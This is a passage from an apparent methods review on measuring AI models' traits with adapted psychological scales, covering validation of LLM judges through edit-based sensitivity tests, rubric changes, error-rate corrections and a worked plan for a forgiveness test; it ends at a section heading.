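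Most of the 20 messages give a model little reason to be guarded, but ratings of its answers to them, including answers about crocodiles, still count towards its guardedness score. On the four messages written for guardedness, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35, but with a median of only seven ratings per model, and the interval includes zero. Across all five factors, the mean correlation was 0.01 when each factor was compared only on the messages written for it. The study had only 25 models, some of them closely related, so it could have missed a moderate link for one or two factors.

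Contreras wrote the 60 scenarios for the same 12 tendencies as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −0.07). This matters for converting questionnaires into scenarios, because it shows that a change of format can remove all agreement even when one person writes both versions for the same constructs. Contreras compared only the statements with behavior, so we don't know whether the scenarios would have predicted it better.

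A converted scale such as ValueBench or STAR resembles the behavioral half of this study, where a model answers a user and a judge scores the answer. The most relevant result for such tests is the agreement between people and judges, which ranges from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. A judge that does well on one construct may therefore do poorly on another.

### Agreement between self-report and judges

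On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. These results are compatible, because two correlations among three measures rarely determine the third.

To see why, put all three scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x_1$ be self-report, $x_2$ the judges' ratings and $x_3$ people's ratings. Self-report and people's ratings each consist of a part that the judges' ratings predict and a remainder:

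$$x_1 = r_{12}x_2 + e_1, \qquad x_3 = r_{23}x_2 + e_3$$

The remainders are uncorrelated with $x_2$ and have variances $1 - r_{12}^2$ and $1 - r_{23}^2$. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

$$r_{13} = r_{12}r_{23} + \operatorname{cov}(e_1, e_3)$$

A covariance can't be larger, in either direction, than the product of the two standard deviations. So $r_{13}$ must lie in the range

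$$r_{12}r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{12}^2)(1 - r_{23}^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings could be anywhere within 0.31 ± 0.68, or from about −0.37 to 1.00. Those two correlations alone therefore don't establish whether it is positive.

Contreras uses a stricter bound, which depends on an extra assumption. Suppose that a single factor, such as how responsive the models really are, accounts for all the agreement among the three scores. If its loadings are $a$ for self-report, $b$ for the judges and $c$ for people, and none is negative, then $r_{12} = ab$, $r_{23} = bc$ and $r_{13} = ac$. Because $b^2$ can't exceed 1,

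$$r_{13} = ac \geq ab^2c = r_{12}r_{23}$$

Under this assumption, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31 (Contreras gives 0.32). The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, which would suggest that self-report and the judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack.

The evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the shortfall, −0.36 to +0.07, includes zero, so Contreras can't exclude a single common factor. Contreras did reject it in an earlier version of the paper, but has since corrected an error in that version's scores. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gives p = .042 before correction for multiple tests, and Contreras notes that the difference wouldn't be significant after correction across the five factors.

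Part of the difference may also be noise. The judges' averages cover all 2,500 replies, or 100 per model, while the human averages cover only 7 to 19 per model. Correcting for unreliability raises the figure from 0.18 to 0.26. A fairer comparison would use the judges' scores for only the 300 replies that people rated.

The correlation between self-report and judge scores rose from 0.53 to 0.67 when length, formatting and exclamation marks were held constant, so if the two do share something extra, it isn't a simple preference for long or heavily formatted replies. Contreras suggests that different models may learn similar patterns in training for how a helpful assistant sounds. A model might then describe itself in those terms, and a judge might give higher scores to replies that fit them, whether or not people find the replies responsive. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal the problem if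 they had all learned the same patterns.

Anyone who validates one automated measure with another runs this risk. A researcher with only the judges' ratings would have seen a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.32 to 0.72) and could reasonably have concluded that the responsiveness questionnaire worked.

### Judges and the length of replies

The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count across models, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras interprets the higher figure as a verbosity bias, meaning that the judges rate verbosity almost entirely by length, while people take length into account only moderately.

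The difference between the human and judge correlations with word count is probably smaller than these figures suggest. With a reliability of 0.31, the human ratings could correlate with word count at no more than about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives 0.79, which is not far below the judges' figure, although the reliability estimate is uncertain. Length is also a reasonable clue to whether a reply contains more than the user wanted, since all the models answered the same 20 messages. Testing whether a judge responds to length alone would require changing a reply's length while keeping its content the same.

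### What AI-specific constructs solve

New constructs let researchers measure behavior that human scales leave out, such as needless disclaimers. Researchers can also drop questions that make little sense for a program, including those about bodily reactions and childhood. A model is less likely to have seen new items and their scoring key in its training data. If the questionnaire still fails to predict behavior, as this one mostly did, researchers have one fewer explanation to consider.

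But someone still has to decide what the scores mean. Factor analysis groups the statements that a researcher chose to write, and naming a group "deference" can overstate what it measures as much as using a name borrowed from a human scale. Scoring by a judge is also still a problem, because a rubric for guardedness can be as ambiguous as one for empathy.

Writing new items also doesn't give models the reference population they lack. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few original ones. A sample from that list would contain many near-copies, and a sample of 25 leading models leaves out most existing models. Models also change quickly, so a scale calibrated on those of early 2026 may not work on their successors.

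Researchers who study models can change the respondent and repeat the test, an advantage over psychologists that Sühr and colleagues emphasize. For example, a researcher could train a copy of a model to refuse more ambiguous requests and then give both versions the guardedness questionnaire. If people and judges noticed the difference in the replies but the self-ratings stayed the same, the questionnaire would not be measuring guarded behavior, even if its alpha were high.

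## Testing whether a judge responds to the construct it is asked to score

Changing a model and repeating the test can expose a bad questionnaire. Researchers can test a judge the same way with much less work, because they only have to edit the text it scores. A valid judge changes its verdict when an edit alters the construct and keeps it when an edit alters only the form. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges this way.

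### Invariance and sensitivity

Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ the same text after an edit $T$. Chen and colleagues define invariance, $S$, over edits that preserve the construct, and sensitivity, $R$, over edits that change it:

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(Tx)\right], \qquad R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\right]$$

Earlier research on judges mostly measured invariance, for example by adding bullet points or swapping the order of two answers. But a judge can have a high S without responding to the construct. Suppose a judge gives every reply a 4 out of 5 for empathy. Its S is 1 because no edit changes its score. It also gives the same scores when the researcher repeats the test, and if human raters give 80% of the replies a 4, it agrees with them 80% of the time. Yet its R is 0, because it would give even an insult a 4.

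A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an R of 1 and an S of 0. Both judges are useless, but both would score 0.5 if we averaged S and R, so Chen and colleagues always report the two scores together.

Comparing judges on R alone can also mislead. In an invented example, judge A changes its verdict after 40% of the edits that alter the construct, and judge B after 30%. But A also changes its verdict after 20% of cosmetic edits, compared with 5% for B, so some of A's apparent sensitivity is probably instability. Moving the cut-off between verdicts changes both rates, so Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-off themselves. If A's R drops to 25% at a cut-off where only 5% of cosmetic edits change its verdict, B is the better judge.

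For each judge, the researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest R while keeping S at 0.90 or above. The match is approximate, because a judge that uses only a few grades has few possible cut-offs.

### Seven judges and exaggerated scientific claims

The construct in this study was overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. The researchers distinguished two kinds. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis". A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, as in "The drug may reduce pain in people of all ages with arthritis". A strength edit makes the claim more certain, as in "The drug reduces pain in adults with arthritis".

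One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. Leaving this decision to people matters because models may share blind spots. In an earlier version of the procedure, the checking model had to confirm that an edit widened the claim, and it rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. The AI judges came from a third set of model families.

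The annotators labeled 478 pairs and agreed with one another 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the claim, and 96 of the 190 intended to preserve it.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
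| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after only 32% of the edits that should have changed them. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of them. A researcher who had measured only invariance would have rated all seven judges as good, and Llama 4 Scout as one of the two best.

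The judges responded more often to scope edits than to strength edits, by 0.121 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). The difference has the same sign for every judge, but is almost zero for Llama 4 Scout. Response rates for specific kinds of edit overlap between the two groups. Judges responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and to 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". They responded to 37.9% of edits that removed the conditions of an observation, which are also strength edits, and this rate is higher than the rates for two of the four kinds of scope edit.

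Chen and colleagues expected strength edits to be hard to notice because deleting a hedge adds no word that a judge could notice. That can't be the full explanation, since the judges noticed a deleted condition more often than an added word such as "substantially" (23.5%).

R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. If a judge called the original sentence exaggerated and the exaggerated version sound, it would be wrong twice and still raise R. Chen and colleagues could have used the human labels to check direction, but they don't report doing so. The proportion of correct responses could therefore be lower than 32%. It could also be higher, because a judge may notice an edit and adjust its grade without crossing the cut-off. Chen and colleagues call R a lower bound for this reason and because annotators may have misread some pairs, but it isn't strictly one, because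 it can include changes in the wrong direction.

The average S of 0.945 also leaves out two kinds of edit that lengthened the sentence, which the researchers excluded because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they preserved the claim. The remaining edits changed formatting, register or word order, so S provides no evidence about length, although the judges in Contreras's study rated verbosity largely in line with word count.

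All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. Chen and colleagues report testing four domains, but they don't name the domains or give results for each. They state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but they acknowledge in the results that they haven't measured this.

Nobody has repeated the test with a psychological trait. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the weakness they found is specific to overclaiming or common to judges in general. Overclaiming is a fairly favorable case because people can compare a claim with its evidence and largely agree on the answer. They may find it harder to agree on which of two replies is more empathetic.

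### Edits for an empathy rubric

A researcher running the same test on a converted empathy scale would need edits of both kinds. Suppose the rubric gives 1 to 5 points for how well a reply recognizes what the user feels and responds to it, and a user writes, "I moved in with my father after his stroke. I miss my old life, and then I feel guilty for missing it." The original reply is, "Of course you miss your old life, and missing it doesn't mean you love him any less. Could your brother take over one weekend a month?"

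| Edit | Edited text | Score should |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order | The question about the brother comes first | Stay the same |
| Change the format | The two sentences become a bulleted list | Stay the same |
| Change a practical detail | "Could your brother take over every other Sunday?" | Stay the same |
| Remove the response to guilt | "Of course you miss your old life." | Fall |
| Name the wrong feeling | "Of course you're angry with him, and being angry doesn't mean you love him any less." | Fall |
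| Replace understanding with general warmth | "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly hard, and I'm here for you." | Fall |
| Belittle the feeling | "Of course you miss your old life, but at least he survived." | Fall |

The edit that makes the reply generically warm is probably the most informative. It keeps the kind tone and approximate length but removes any sign that the model understood this particular user. If the score stays at 5, the judge is probably scoring tone. If the score falls only when the reply belittles the user, the judge detects unkindness but little else.

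The last column also gives the expected direction of each score change, so the researcher can count only changes in that direction. Reversing some of the pairs, so that the weaker reply is the original, would show whether the judge raises scores as readily as it lowers them.

Whether an edit preserves the construct depends on the rubric. Chen and colleagues could treat a more formal style as a cosmetic change because formality doesn't make a scientific claim broader. A more formal style might affect empathy, though, since "It is understandable that you miss your former circumstances" sounds colder than the original. Human raters should decide whether such edits preserve the construct before the judge scores them, and the researcher should leave out any kind of edit the raters can't agree on.

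The same edit can also belong to different groups under two definitions of empathy. In the STAR example about the sister who missed a birthday dinner, adding "That must have hurt" to the reply "See it from her side first" would make it more empathetic under the rubric above. But the addition shouldn't affect STAR's verdict, which depends only on the action the model recommends.

### How the rubric changes what a judge measures

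A judge can follow its rubric well and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier conclusion for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. In the study, teams of three AI agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination, and in some trials every agent received the others' messages. A judge then compared each agent's output with six facts about the trip and listed the facts the output contradicted.

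The average contradiction rate was 0.289 when agents exchanged no messages and 0.554 when they received all of them. Rodrigues took the increase of 0.265 to mean that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. But if the planner caught the error and wrote, "The booking agent lists Lisbon, but our task says Barcelona," the judge would still flag the sentence because it contains a statement that is incompatible with the facts.

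Rodrigues had three judges from different developers label each fact in 1,832 saved outputs, separating wrong values that the agent asserted as its own from those it attributed to another source. For asserted errors, sharing messages made a difference of −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). When Rodrigues also counted attributed errors, the same labels gave an increase of 0.200, fairly close to the original figure. In 49 of 50 outputs from teammates that had received the wrong destination, most of the judges agreed that the agent was only reporting it.

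So a better judge with the same instructions would have made the same mistake. The problem also affected one condition much more than the other, because agents can only report each other's errors if they see each other's messages. This created a difference between the conditions rather than just adding noise to both.

Sharing messages may still affect asserted errors. The original comparison had only ten trials with shared messages, and no human has checked the labels. In 40 new trials per condition, the difference in asserted errors was −0.051 when two judges had to agree that a value was asserted, and +0.016 when one was enough. But attributed errors accounted for most of the original increase under all three of the first re-scoring judges.

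The same confusion could easily arise with a converted scale. A judge that looks for any mention of immediate action would count "You could book the trip now, but check your savings first" as impulsive advice.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, shows how much scores can change when only the rubric changes. One model plays a user in distress, and a judge scores the whole conversation on one of 19 metrics, such as crisis detection or whether the chatbot's empathy is genuine. Three models each had one conversation per metric in Mexican Spanish, 57 in all, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every conversation twice.

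The standard rubric uses a scale from 1 to 10, with descriptions for different ranges. The strict rubric has five pass-or-fail criteria, each worth two points. For crisis detection, a chatbot scores a 7 or 8 on the standard rubric if it recognizes most signs of a crisis, asks relevant safety questions and sounds suitably urgent. The strict criteria also include dropping general conversation once a sign of crisis appears, and distinguishing passive distress from an active crisis. A chatbot that failed only those two could plausibly get an 8 on the standard rubric, but it would get a 6 on the strict one.

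| Model | Mean, standard rubric | Mean, strict rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 |
| All 57 conversations | 8.49 | 7.14 |

The top two models swapped ranks, although the judge and the conversations were the same. The average score for genuine empathy fell from 6.3 to 3.3, while the average score for remembering earlier parts of the conversation rose from 9.3 to 10.

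No clinician scored these 57 conversations, so there are no expert scores to check either rubric against. Chacón Sartori calls the higher standard scores inflation, which assumes that the strict rubric is closer to the truth. It may be closer, since specific criteria leave the judge less room for a general impression, but it also rests on assumptions, such as giving all five criteria equal weight. Part of the drop in scores comes from the scales themselves, because a chatbot that fails everything gets a 1 on the standard scale and a 0 on the strict one. With a single conversation per metric, neither ranking is good evidence about which model is better.

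### Judge errors that differ between models

Even with the right rubric, a judge will misclassify some replies. For a yes-or-no verdict, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly trait-positive replies that the judge labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative replies that it labels negative. (This is the usual statistical meaning of sensitivity, and it differs from Chen and colleagues' R, which concerns edits.)

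Suppose 60% of model A's replies and 50% of model B's are truly empathetic, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The last column shows what happens if specificity falls to 0.70 for model B only, perhaps because the judge mistakes B's warm style for empathy.

| Out of 100 replies | Model A | Model B | Model B, specificity 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly empathetic | 60 | 50 | 50 |
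| Correctly labeled empathetic | 57 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrongly labeled empathetic | 6 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Total labeled empathetic | 63 | 55 | 62.5 |

When the judge makes the same errors on both models, the observed difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, but A still scores higher. When the judge is more lenient towards B, the difference shrinks to 0.5 points. If the judge's specificity for B fell below 0.69, B would appear more empathetic than A. Testing more scenarios wouldn't remove this bias.

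Researchers can correct for errors of this kind if they know the two rates. If $\theta$ is the true rate of trait-positive replies, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the judge's expected rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ and inserting the observed rate $\hat{p}$ gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For model A, this is (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1 - q_0)/(2 - q_0 - q_1)$ and too low when it is above. That threshold is 75% for the judge in this example, so a model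 whose true rate was 90% would appear to have 87%.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Human labels are correct. Researchers estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample of replies, called a calibration set, that both people and the judge have labeled. If people disagree, the researchers need a rule for settling the label.
- The judge does better than chance, so that $q_0 + q_1$ is greater than 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the same condition as a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. Near chance, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become very large.
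- The calibration set is big enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 labeled replies are needed for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide.
- The judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set as in the replies being scored.

The last assumption is often the weakest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses error rates from 164 labeled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates among its limitations. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of positive replies changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label. In the example above, the errors also depend on which model wrote the reply. If the researcher applies A's specificity of 0.85 to B, B's corrected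 rate is (0.625 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 59.4%. The corrected rates for A and B then differ by only 0.6 percentage points, although the true difference is 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences in real data, using answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. A judge's quality can be summarized as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, this value was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's in mathematics, and 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's in biology. When the judge's error rates differ between models, correcting both models' scores with the same rates can make the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. In one case, this correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

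Fiedler recommends estimating a judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones. He also tested an alternative that starts from the human labels for each model. Suppose people label 50% of a sample of model B's replies as empathetic, while the judge labels 62% of the same sample and 64% of all B's replies as empathetic. In its simplest form, this method adds the 2-point difference between the judge's two figures to the human figure, giving 52%. The method was more stable in his simulations when the judge was poor, but it needs human labels for every model.

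No correction formula can help when the judge doesn't respond to the construct at all. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations from AI agents that handle transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the observed rate was zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero either.

STAR's researchers found no errors in 100 verdicts, so the correction would probably be small unless the judge's errors were concentrated in a few models. ValueBench's ratings run from 0 to 10, so they would need a version of the correction for more than two categories, which Lee and colleagues also discuss.

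### What consistency and agreement can show

The practical case for AI judges is strong. STAR's judge had to classify about 1.1 million replies, far more than any research team could pay people to read. Rodrigues's three judges re-scored 1,832 outputs for $2.71, and that low price let a researcher find and correct a mistake that might otherwise have stayed in the literature. Chehbouni and colleagues note that supporters also argue that judges can stand in for people and give reasons for their verdicts.

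AI judges vary in how consistently they grade, though supporters can cite consistency as an advantage of using the same judge and rubric for every reply. When Chen and colleagues repeated items at the most deterministic setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same grade every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 41% of the time. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 was the more sensitive judge, with an R of 0.56 against 0.41, so choosing the most repeatable judge would have meant missing more of the exaggerated claims.

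*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) measures reliability by repeating each judgment 100 times and calculating how consistent the verdicts are. This can detect random variation in a judge's verdicts, but not a mistake the judge makes consistently.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some reliability statistics barely describe the judge. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 of these answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

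A perfect judge would also have got a KR-20 of 0.52, so the low figure isn't evidence that this judge was unreliable. KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the same error rate of 4.7%, it ranged from 0.01 for very similar answers to 0.68 for very different ones. The judge's error rates were much more informative. It marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a researcher would know which ones to rewrite.

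Agreement between judges from different developers is somewhat better evidence, because the result is then less likely to reflect one judge's quirks. In EMPATH, GPT-5.4 scored the same 57 conversations on the standard rubric. Its scores correlated with Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 0.84, 93% were within one point, and the models ranked in the same order under both judges. But most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were between 8 and 10, so agreement within one point is fairly easy to reach. Changing the rubric also changed the ranking, and comparing two judges that use the same rubric can't reveal a problem with that rubric.

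Agreement with people is the most direct support for a judge, but its value depends on the labels. Researchers often validate judges on public sets of paired answers, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. Chen and colleagues examined five public sets with simple programs that used only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. On the four sets that had pairs to compare, the programs matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers.

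Another set, RewardBench, was designed to prevent a bias towards long answers, but always choosing the shorter answer matched 59.7% of the labels. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing quality. These figures don't prove that the labels are wrong, since people may prefer shorter or longer answers in some cases, and strings of letters carry some meaning. But a researcher who reports that a judge agrees with 70% of human labels should also report how often choosing by word count alone matches them.

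Human raters and the AI judge may have answered different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. One paper gave the judge its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, another used scales up to 100, and the third gave no definition. A correlation between such ratings shows that they have something in common, but not that they both measure fluency.

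Experts may disagree too much about traits such as empathy to provide a clear standard. In a small side study for EMPATH, two psychologists compared conversations from two other chatbots and said which they preferred, agreeing with each other in only 47% of 17 cases. A judge agreed with one of them in 76% of 21 cases and with the other in 60% of 15. Chacón Sartori notes that the judge agreed with each psychologist at least as well as they agreed with each other, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. When two experts agree no more often than they would by chance, a judge's agreement with one of them reflects that expert's preferences, so the researcher still needs a rubric that both experts can apply in the same way.

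## What to validate after a scale has been adapted

Even with a rubric that both experts can apply, the forgiveness test's definition and scenarios would still be untested, and its results would have no known link to what assistants do elsewhere. Psychologists face a similar problem when they move a questionnaire to another language or culture, and the International Test Commission publishes guidelines for such adaptations. Lin cites a checklist for these guidelines and takes from the wider literature on adaptation the principle that a researcher must show that the construct itself makes sense in the new setting, because being able to reword the items is little evidence that it does.

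Lin's workflow, first released in 2025, applies this principle to language models as a sequence of steps. The researcher defines the construct, writes and reviews the items, checks that scores are stable, and only then asks what they measure. Lin also recommends preregistration, or filing the plan before collecting the data. Without it, a researcher can explain away almost any disappointing result. The plan below for the invented forgiveness test therefore includes, for each claim, a result that would refute it.

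| Step | Claim | Test | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine the construct | Assistants' advice can be more or less forgiving | Two outsiders apply the definition to 50 replies | They often disagree about which replies fit it |
| Log dropped content | The scenarios still cover the definition | Record every lost item and the reason | A whole part of the construct has disappeared |
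| Review the scenarios | Users could send these messages, and sensible people could answer either way | Ratings by experts and by ordinary users | Most raters find a message artificial or see only one acceptable answer |
| Compare wordings | Advice depends on the quarrel, not the phrasing | Two versions of every message, with repeated runs | Models change rank between versions |
| Test people on both forms | The scenarios keep a link to the original scale | The same people take both tests | The scores barely correlate |
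| Test other constructs | The score isn't deference, caution or politeness | Measures of each on the same models | Forgiveness goes with deference as closely as with other measures of forgiveness |
| Validate the judge | Verdicts follow the advice in the reply | Human labels, edited replies and several judges | Verdicts follow tone, or errors favor one model |
| Predict outside behavior | High scorers also give forgiving advice elsewhere | New conversations and tasks, scored without the model's name | The score predicts no better than reply length does |

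If the human study fails, the researcher can stop claiming a link to the original scale and still measure the advice that models give, but if the judge fails, there is no usable score.

### From ten statements to forty messages

Lin uses conscientiousness as an example of redefining a construct. In people, it involves effort and self-discipline, which a researcher can't assume a language model has. The researcher therefore keeps the core idea of organized, dependable behavior and looks for it in well-structured answers and careful instruction-following. Similarly, the core of forgiveness is giving up resentment towards someone who has done wrong, and for an assistant the definition could become "how far the assistant recommends that a wronged user let the grievance go".

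Writing this down shows a fault in the original rubric, which treated urging the user to end the friendship and urging the user to forgive as opposites. Someone can forgive Dana and never rely on her again, or keep seeing her while still resenting her. The new rubric needs one score for letting go of the grievance and another for restoring the friendship.

The log of dropped content then shows how much of the original scale is left. It might start like this, with invented items:

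| Original statement | Decision | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| I find it easy to forgive people who let me down | Turn into requests for advice | How easily the respondent forgives |
| I hold grudges for a long time | Write messages about old quarrels as well as new ones | How long the respondent's own anger lasts |
| I have forgiven someone who never apologized | Write messages without an apology | What the respondent has actually done |
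| I lie awake going over what people did to me | Drop | Unwanted thoughts |

If adapting a forgiveness scale removes every item about unwanted thoughts, no later result can support a claim about that part of forgiveness. With a log of removed items for STAR, nobody would have to estimate how many statements each trait lost.

Experts on forgiveness should check whether the messages cover its definition, and ordinary users should check whether anyone would send them. Lin asks expert reviewers to look for prompts that a model may have memorized, wording that drives the answer, and instructions that make the test measure compliance. "What would a very forgiving person tell me to do about Dana?" has the last problem, because a model can answer it well whatever advice it normally gives.

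Reviewers should also say which advice they would give. If nearly all of them would tell a user to stay away from a violent partner, the message can be used to check safety, but it shouldn't count towards a forgiveness score.

The researcher then writes a second version of each message with the same facts. "She has apologized" can become "She said she was sorry", but not "She claims to be sorry", which would cast doubt on the apology. Lin distinguishes three sources of instability: a model may answer differently when the researcher repeats a prompt, rewords it, or changes the settings or model version. Commercial services can return different answers to the same request even with settings that favor the most likely word.

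Lin suggests repeating the test until the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends no more than, say, 0.2 points to either side on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, this takes about 25 runs. Each run also has to produce a new answer. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how large a benchmark with AI judges needs to be, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer. If Anand had not noticed this, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

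People also change some of their answers when the wording changes, so demanding perfect consistency from a model would be unfair. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality in the original wording and in a paraphrase, and for comparison had 150 people in the United States answer both versions. Most models were about as consistent as the people. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which shouldn't matter, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. Messages to an assistant have no answer options, but the order in which a user mentions two courses of action could have a similar effect.

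### Adapting measures with a model's help

ValueBench and STAR both had a language model do most of the rewriting. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026 by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, does this on a larger scale and with more human checks. It converted existing benchmarks and expert proposals into 809 metrics. Each metric names one behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and labels it desirable or harmful.

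Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics from the criteria in each source, and experts on the team revised, merged or removed them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios per metric, each with one version for teenagers and one for adults. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six exchanges, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behavior had occurred. With ten target models, this produced 48,540 conversations.

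Some sources changed substantially during adaptation. One benchmark covered risks to children, so the team created equivalent situations for adults. A taxonomy of harms had definitions but no prompts, so the team wrote scenarios from the definitions. Any evidence for the original sources can't cover these additions.

As in STAR, a researcher should check the scenarios and the verdicts separately, because an accurate verdict doesn't make the scenario a good test. In the human checks, 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. But when the experts assessed whether the conversations tested the metric properly, they said yes in only 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in 10 and said no in 3.

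Only four of the 18 metrics had several reviewers, and on those metrics pairs of reviewers agreed in 44% to 73% of cases, so the human standard was also uncertain. The review is still more informative than a single agreement figure, because the team can use it to identify which scenarios to rewrite.

In the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, all ten models failed every test of whether they avoid intruding on a user's planning. The researchers rightly want to audit the rubric and the verdicts before attributing this result entirely to the models.

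The simulated users also make the results harder to interpret. They were instructed to draw out a failure and to change tactics if the assistant resisted, and experts on the team rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The pass rates therefore describe behavior under pressure, not how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. In the forgiveness test, if the user demanded six times to hear that Dana deserves no second chance, the score would reflect resistance to pressure as well as forgiveness.

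### People who take both tests

The researcher next recruits 300 people to complete the original ten-item scale and respond to the 40 messages. A random half say what they would do themselves, and the other half write advice to the user. Trained readers and the AI judge score these replies with the rubric they use for models.

If the original scale correlates at 0.50 with what people would do but at 0.15 with the advice they give, the situations work and the problem is the change from action to advice. Low correlations in both halves would suggest that the problem is the situations themselves. In the human study of personality tests written by GPT-4, correlations between the two formats ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, so about 0.40 would be respectable. With 150 people in each half, the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 would be about 0.26 to 0.53.

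The participants also complete a questionnaire on conflict avoidance. Before testing any model, the researcher should doubt that the test measures forgiveness if the participants' advice correlates as strongly with conflict avoidance as with forgiveness.

### How many scenarios and how many judges

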